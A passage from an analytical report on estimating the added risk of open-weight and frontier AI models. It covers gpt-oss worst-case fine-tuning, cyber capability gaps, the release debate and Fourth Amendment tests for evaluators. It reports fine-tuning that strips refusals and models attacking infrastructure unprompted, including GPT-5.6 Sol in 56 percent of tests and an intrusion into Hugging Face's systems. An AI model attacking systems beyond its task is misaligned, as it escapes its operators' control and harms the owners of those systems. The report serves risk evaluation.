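| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools | People had long used Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| Assess existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms could remove images, but the software was everywhere |
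| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model | Vast numbers of images, with real victims |
| Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders could use the same models and knew their own systems better | Very hard, since many of the models run on a phone |
| State the assumptions | Defenders would keep better tools and invest in using them | Models already released would remain in use |

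Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models to be low for software flaws and considerable for fake images. Such images were an old harm, but open models let people without editing skills make them of a specific person. Under the framework, giving people a capability that others already had can therefore count as a serious added risk.

They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six of the studies had incomplete analyses. Those six could still be right, but they did not show on their own whether open models had increased the danger.

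The framework has held up better than the low estimate for software flaws. That estimate was based on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, and open models can now carry out some attacks from start to finish. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their framework could not be used to decide whether to release a model, because it has no method for weighing benefits against risks and does not cover unforeseen dangers.

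### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI assessed its gpt-oss models unusually thoroughly before releasing them in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could adapt the larger model until it reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

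In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to retrain the model as a capable attacker would. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a similar model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without reducing its general ability. They then gave one version web access and trained it on biology problems, and trained another on 264 hacking challenges. OpenAI did not release either version.

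A test of the released model alone would have missed much of the risk. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the adapted version scored above the expert baseline.

Even so, the adapted biology model beat o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on only one of four internal tests, and by a single point. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Training made little difference in cybersecurity, where every version scored below o3. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. A well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching published code, but doing so on a live system would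 probably attract attention.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas, so it reached the same conclusion about gpt-oss. It then compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The adapted gpt-oss generally scored highest in biology, mostly by small margins. Without web access, the released version scored about the same as an open rival on most of the tests. In the 2026 version of the study, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

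### Would other comparison models have changed the answer?

Other open models did not affect the answer to OpenAI's first question, because its High threshold in biology is defined relative to the tools available in 2021. But the answer did depend on o3, so if OpenAI had underestimated o3, it could have underestimated gpt-oss too. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, noted that scores had already passed the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the assessment relied heavily on the fourth, which was about mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent.

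The second answer depended entirely on the comparison models, which is the usual weakness of a post-AI baseline. All three came from Chinese companies, and two were too new to be included in a set of outside tests by SecureBio. If those companies had kept their weights private, gpt-oss with the same scores would have been a large advance in what anyone could download.

The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harmful tasks but did not retrain the three models it was compared with. This probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more credible. However, both the original and the retrained gpt-oss clearly beat the other three models on questions about practical laboratory problems, which is evidence against that conclusion.

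On balance, OpenAI had good evidence that gpt-oss added little in August 2025. That evidence does not cover the much stronger open models of 2026. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical without any single large step.

### How far behind are open models?

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that open models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones in cybersecurity. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

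AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones requiring more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. It also tested models on attacks on simulated networks, including the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs. For each open-weight model, it then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

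GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks. On the simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

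Later measurements broadly agree. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a comparison by the research organisation Epoch AI that combines several cybersecurity tests, though some models' scores come from only a few of them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger security. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability instead.

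| Measurement | Open model | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |
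| Raschka, December, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |

The figures don't all use the same dates. Raschka's gap was 64 days when Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The gap also seems longer in cybersecurity than in general ability, so a general index may make open models look more dangerous than they are. All these estimates leave out any stronger models that closed developers haven't released.

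The risk can grow even if the gap stays the same, because the open models keep improving. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps of the 32-step attack. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an earlier Kimi model, K3. K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, according to CAISI (2026). The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

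CAISI turned off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than CAISI did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The open model may therefore be more useful to an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, despite its lower score.

### What is a delay worth?

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good unrestricted model. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders fix half of the remaining ones every two months. About 250 flaws would be left after four months, 88 after seven, and 31 after ten. Cutting the gap from ten months to four would leave attackers with eight times as many flaws to exploit.

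The delay helps only if defenders have access to the closed model and use the time. How quickly fixes reach users also matters. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders gain much less from finding flaws several months early if attackers can use each fix to locate the flaw.

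Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks people have exaggerated their danger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he recalls arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April. He expected an open Mythos to accelerate existing trends in cyberattacks rather than cause a sudden jump in risk. In his view, GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, with little public sign of serious harm more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software flaws then became public in October. Lambert still largely holds his view, but says he is nervous about it.

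GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April, because defenders had several more months to prepare for it. It also scores lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index, at 160 versus 165. The October disclosures don't refute Lambert either, since defenders may have found many of the flaws first. The acceleration he predicts is plausible, but it can still do great damage if attacks speed up more than repairs.

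### Most developers don't show their working

Few developers of open models have tested them as OpenAI tested gpt-oss. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria for evaluations suited to open weights, and most met none.

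Given this finding, outsiders have little basis for accepting a claim that one of the other 36 families adds no risk. The finding doesn't show that those families are dangerous, since a poorly tested model may still be harmless. Even good test results at release may stop applying, because other people may later retrain the model. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers specify in advance which changes would require a new comparison. Released weights can't be recalled, but the new result could still alert defenders and guide the next release.

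### The case for release

Some research is impossible without the weights. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* finds that retraining a model for a special purpose and examining how it works inside mostly depend on having them. Companies that sell access to closed models usually allow little of either. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. Scientists also need a model to remain available so that others can repeat their experiments, and developers of closed models regularly retire old ones.

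Open models also give customers cheaper alternatives. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and no supplier can withdraw the model. There is less evidence for the wider economic benefits. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open AI models and relied partly on estimates for open-source software.

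In July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter also signed by OpenAI, Google, Meta and many other companies, argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or AI services and would profit from wider use. But a real case supports their argument. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

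### The case for restriction

In the same article, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, much faster than a hospital can replace its systems. Low prices help criminals as well as customers. Defenders could get some of the same benefit from special access to closed models.

The strongest argument for restriction is that a mistake is permanent, and the industry letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. If a company underestimates an open model, the rest of society has to adapt. OpenAI's experiment also casts doubt on one possible remedy, cutting biology data from training. The company had roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar closed model trained without that reduction.

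These arguments support different rules for different models. Releasing a model much less capable than those anyone can already download adds little danger and may still be useful for research. The first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability adds much more danger, especially where closed models' safeguards have been working. In that case, a developer could offer supervised access first and publish the weights after defenders have had time to prepare. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar tiered system, in which developers release more as they show that doing so is safe.

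American policy does not yet work this way. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's voluntary safety review for advanced models apparently excludes open-weight ones, and he argues that it should cover them.

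## Do the courts' tests improve AI risk assessment?

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to predict what strangers will be able to do with them. American judges have spent a century deciding how much a new tool adds to what its users could already do, so their tests might help people who evaluate AI models.

Most writing that connects the Fourth Amendment with AI treats AI as a police tool. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, for example, concerns software that searches street footage. Bankston and Soltani did not apply their tenfold rule to AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz comes closer in *Levels of Friction*, where he argues that less friction is usually better, but that friction is often needed to limit activities that burden others. The tenfold rule rests on a similar idea. Nobody appears to have turned the courts' tests into questions for AI evaluators, so the versions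 below are only a proposal.

### Four legal tests as questions

In *Kyllo*, the Supreme Court compared using a heat camera with entering the house, the other way to learn how warm it was inside. An evaluator could similarly ask what else a user would have needed to get the same result without the model. The kind of alternative matters, as well as how much effort it takes. Officers generally need a warrant to enter a house, so the camera let them avoid going to a judge as well as some work. A model that replaces a week in a library only saves effort, but one that replaces a reluctant specialist, or a supplier who checks customers, removes someone who could have refused to help.

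Under the mosaic theory, an evaluator would assess what all of a model's help enables together, because scoring each answer separately could miss a dangerous project made up of harmless-looking requests. OpenAI already uses this idea in its safeguards. Its system card for Astra explains that in difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals a harmful intention, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI also improved how its protections against cyberattacks connect separate conversations. An evaluator could go further and consider the combined help a person gets from several models.

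*Chatrie* suggests judging a tool by how much power it puts within reach, even if people use little of it. The police obtained records of two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements, but the majority considered the whole database they could choose from. An evaluator would therefore measure the most that a determined user could get from a model, not what an average customer gets. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already calls for this. Its testers are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, the best tools available, and extra training if the company plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. Applying this test to AI goes further than the ruling, because the search in *Chatrie* took place only when the police acquired some data, while evaluators have to act before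 anyone misuses the model.

An evaluator following the tenfold rule would ask whether a cost that used to limit misuse has disappeared. The useful figure is the cost per success, because a cheap attempt that nearly always fails may be worth little. The evaluator also needs some evidence that the old cost stopped anyone.

### Three cases

The questions give mixed answers about the laboratory trial of AI help for novices, OpenAI's Astra model and its open-weight gpt-oss.

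| Question | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Astra | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What else would the user have needed? (*Kyllo*) | Nothing more, for the five who finished without AI | Specialists, for a small group; little, for a state | A different open model |
| What does the combined help enable? (mosaic theory) | No gain shown in the whole workflow | A complete attack | Little shown alone, but a series of releases could add up |
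| How much power is within reach? (*Chatrie*) | Not measured | A great deal, but safeguards restrict it | The whole model, for anyone, though below High |
| Has a limiting cost disappeared? (tenfold rule) | No | No, against the older model; probably, against specialists | Not because of this release |

### What the laboratory trial couldn't measure

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, five novices completed the core laboratory work with the internet alone, so AI was not essential to it. But outside a trial, a novice would have to get a laboratory and materials from people who might ask questions, and the results don't show whether a model would help anyone do that.

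The mosaic question is useful here because the partial results looked better for AI than the final ones. For each task, the researchers estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that AI helped people get further, but the AI group was no more likely to finish the whole workflow. An evaluator who saw only the task figures might conclude that AI had put the workflow within reach. The researchers' pooled analysis, which covers separate tasks rather than a complete project, suggests that AI makes completing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely. The range around that estimate is 0.69 to 2.35, which runs from a reduction of nearly a third to more than a doubling.

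The trial provides little evidence on the *Chatrie* question, because it measured the help that novices actually got from the models. Some participants hardly used them, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. Still, an ability is of no use to a novice who can't get it out of the model, so "within reach" has to mean within reach of a particular kind of user.

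The tenfold question has the clearest answer. The rule requires the cost per success to fall by 90 percent. If AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely and adds nothing to the cost per participant, the cost per success falls by only 30 percent. Even at the top of the plausible range, where success is 2.62 times as likely, it falls by 62 percent.

One objection to borrowing any of these tests is that judges rule on past events, while evaluators have to predict. In *Chatrie*, for example, the Supreme Court had a full record of what the police had done with the data. The best reply is that, as Justice Kagan wrote, quoting a 1948 decision, a search must be "good or bad when it starts", so the law also needs rules that people can apply beforehand.

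That reply works for a police officer, who knows the place, the purpose and the device, but less well for an evaluator, who knows only the device. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish, but fewer than 7 percent of either group did. If specialists can be this wrong about an eight-week experiment they designed themselves, they won't be able to use a legal rule to predict what millions of strangers will do.

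### Why Astra gets two answers

The answer to the *Kyllo* question for Astra depends on who uses it. A small criminal group would have needed specialists, who could refuse to help, while a state agency may already employ them. Judges rarely have this problem, because the Fourth Amendment protects people against the state and a court knows which police force used the device. An AI evaluator has to consider harm by anyone, and could ask the question separately for each kind of actor, from ordinary users to governments. This works when some person wants the outcome, but the evaluator still wouldn't know how many such people there are.

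None of the four questions deals properly with outcomes that nobody wants. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by a model as a separate route to harm from misuse by criminals. After some of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company built a simulated test in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. No user had asked for these attacks, so asking what else the user would have needed makes no sense. *Artificial Intelligence and Fourth Amendment Searches* finds a similar gap in *Kyllo*, whose rule covers an officer who decides how to use a device but not surveillance technology that chooses for itself whom to watch.

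Astra is the clearest example of combined help. A browser confines a web page's code to a restricted area called a sandbox, so one flaw is often not enough to take over the computer. Astra found several previously unknown flaws and built a chain of steps that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's accounts of the operating-system trial are less consistent, because its announcement describes Astra as combining several flaws, while the system card describes a finished attack that used only one.

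How much of Astra's capability users can access depends on OpenAI's safeguards. On a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. This is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts. But an evaluator should report both what a model can do without safeguards and how much of that a determined user can still get. *Chatrie* gives a good reason to report what the model can do without safeguards, but it doesn't help estimate how much a determined user can still get.

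Whether Astra passes the tenfold mark depends on what it is compared with. Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much in computing as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token for both. That is well short of tenfold. Astra probably passes the mark when compared with human specialists, but OpenAI hasn't published the price of its browser trial or an estimate of what a human team would charge.

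All four questions also leave out what defenders gain. After the supervised trials, OpenAI had Astra write reports on the flaws it had found and propose repairs. Orin Kerr's theory of equilibrium-adjustment is a better guide here, because it covers changes in both directions. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of his work, quotes him saying that when technology dramatically reduces the government's power, courts "can loosen the legal regulation to help restore it". OpenAI similarly gives the balance between cyberattack and defence as the reason for its High threshold in cybersecurity. But the review calls Kerr's approach only "a framework of sorts", and neither he nor OpenAI provides a way to measure the balance.

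### When everybody already has a similar model

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, anyone could already download other models that scored about as well on most of the company's biology tests. Someone without gpt-oss could have used another free model instead, so the release added little by the *Kyllo* test.

This answer has the same weakness as the general public use condition in *Kyllo*. A release looks safer as more people own similar models, even though the total danger from AI can grow as those models spread. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse an open model if they had one. The first release reaches 300 of them, and a second, equally capable model reaches another 100 who had not come across the first. The second release adds fewer dangerous users than the first, but it still raises the total to 400.

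Evaluators should leave out the availability condition and keep the rest of the question. Availability is relevant to how much a single release adds, but it doesn't measure how much danger exists.

Most of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss covered separate bottlenecks, usually with harmless substitutes, so they could not show what someone might achieve by combining the answers. The combined effect of successive releases matters too, but no single developer can assess it in advance. Somebody would also have to decide which companies' models to assess together, much as a judge must decide which officers' observations belong to one mosaic.

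*Chatrie* fits gpt-oss better than it fits Astra, since anyone who downloads the weights has the whole model and nobody can take it back. OpenAI was therefore right to judge gpt-oss by what a retrained version could do. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to improve its performance, such as having it choose the best of several actions at each step, but none added more than four percentage points. They acknowledge that a real attacker might do better with more elaborate tools or with training examples of real unknown flaws, which they did not have. OpenAI could use the *Chatrie* question to decide what to measure, but it needed its High threshold to decide how much power was too much.

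The answer to the tenfold question is also fairly reassuring for this release. Before gpt-oss came out, people had already published versions of other open models with the refusals removed, so an unrestricted model was cheap to obtain. Adapting gpt-oss for biology would have cost far more, but if the first attacker published the result, later attackers would not have had to pay for that work.

The answers about gpt-oss conflict because the tests measure different things. *Kyllo* and the tenfold rule measure what the release changed when other open models are the baseline, while *Chatrie* leads an evaluator to consider everything the model can do. Choosing between these approaches is much the same as choosing between a post-AI and a pre-AI baseline, and none of the courts' tests determines which to choose.

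### What the tests add to "net new"

OpenAI's "net new" criterion already covers most of the *Kyllo* and tenfold questions, because it takes account of scale, actor and cost. The *Kyllo* question adds the kind of obstacle that the model removes. Two attacks may each have needed $100,000 of outside help, one to pay for computers and the other to pay experts who had to agree to take part. A model that removes the need for the experts may be more dangerous, even if it saves the same amount. OpenAI could include the kind of obstacle in its description of a harm, but the criterion doesn't require it to.

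The tenfold rule adds a minimum size, which "net new" lacks, but the number ten has no special meaning for AI. If the price of an attack falls threefold, from $60,000 to $20,000, a group with $50,000 can afford one for the first time. If the price falls a hundredfold, from $1,000 to $10, the same group could already afford 50 attacks. It can now afford 5,000, which matters only if the extra attacks do more harm. Evaluators would learn more by asking who can afford an attack at the new price but couldn't at the old one.

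The mosaic theory changes the evidence evaluators need more than it changes the definition of "net new." That term already refers to a complete harm, such as an attack with thousands of casualties, so evaluators who apply it carefully should not be satisfied with scores on separate steps. *Chatrie* adds the least, because OpenAI's testing rules already require its staff to look for the most a model can do.

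OpenAI has also used "net new" for two different comparisons, a more basic problem that can be found without a legal test. Its policy defines the phrase by comparison with what people could do without the most advanced AI. Four months later, Wallace and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, concluded that gpt-oss might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities", based mainly on comparisons with other recent AI models. They may not have meant the phrase in its technical sense. But a reader who assumed they did would think the model added little to the tools of 2021, which is a much stronger claim than their comparisons support.

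### Would evaluators agree more often?

Lower courts disagreed for eight years after *Carpenter* about how much location data the police could obtain without a warrant, and the Fourth Circuit split evenly in *Chatrie*. Evaluators who adopted the courts' tests would probably disagree in similar ways about how much help from an AI system is too much.

Courts eventually settle some disagreements, mostly because a higher court can overrule the others, but AI evaluation has no body with that power. A developer usually decides for itself whether its model has reached a threshold, whereas a judge has no stake in whether a police device succeeds.

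Unlike judges, evaluators can repeat a test, which is a large advantage. Judges who disagree about a pole camera can't repeat the surveillance with one condition changed, but OpenAI and Irregular could resolve much of their disagreement about Astra and hardened software by testing the same target with the same time and tools.

Another objection is that whether something is a search is a yes-or-no question, while risk has degrees. The best reply is that many decisions about AI are also yes or no. A developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't, and someone has to make that decision from a range of estimates. Judges also consider degrees later, when they decide whether a search was reasonable.

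But a yes-or-no answer can leave readers unaware of how much depended on a scoring choice. On a 60-question test of practical biological knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, below the threshold of 80 percent. It had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent. This choice decided whether Astra passed two or three of the four tests for High capability in biology. The cautious scoring is sensible, and it follows the reasoning in *Chatrie* by counting what the model might be able to do, even where it refused. OpenAI treated the model as High, as a precaution, and said that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

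Evaluators can also act while they are in doubt. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls on Astra while it was still unsure whether the model was Critical. A court that could not rule out a search would still have to decide whether one had taken place. If evaluators copied this part of the law, they would lose the useful option of taking precautions before they are sure.

Given these objections, the four questions are only modestly useful. They can help an evaluator remember to look for a missing comparison, a partial result or a hidden assumption about the user. The evaluator can't use them to predict how people will behave, assess a model that acts on its own, or determine how much risk is acceptable.

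### What an evaluation report could state

Much of the disagreement comes from details that reports leave out. Developers could reduce it without adopting any legal test by stating the outcome, actor, cost, scale, baseline and date in every evaluation report. The table lists these six items for OpenAI's supervised browser trial of Astra.

| Item | What to state | OpenAI's browser trial |
|---|---|---|
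| Outcome | The complete result, and which steps the test left out | A working attack on the public release of a widely used browser |
| Actor | The user's skills, resources and access to the model | Astra itself, with experts supervising but contributing no ideas |
| Cost | Money and time per success, and whether the model replaced anyone who could have refused | 41 hours, with up to 64 subordinate agents; no price |
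| Scale | How many targets, attempts and successes | One browser; no number of attempts |
| Baseline | The people, tools and models in the comparison | None for this trial |
| Date | When the test took place, and what would require a new one | Shortly before the release in September 2026; no condition for repeating it |

The date of an assessment matters because both the model and the baseline change. A result from before release may no longer hold once users have better tools, and a comparison with the best rival may be out of date within months.

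The most important information missing from the browser trial is what the attack cost and how human specialists would have compared. OpenAI could provide both without naming the browser or describing the attack. It could give a team of specialists the same target and a fixed budget, then publish only whether they succeeded and how many hours and dollars they and Astra each needed.
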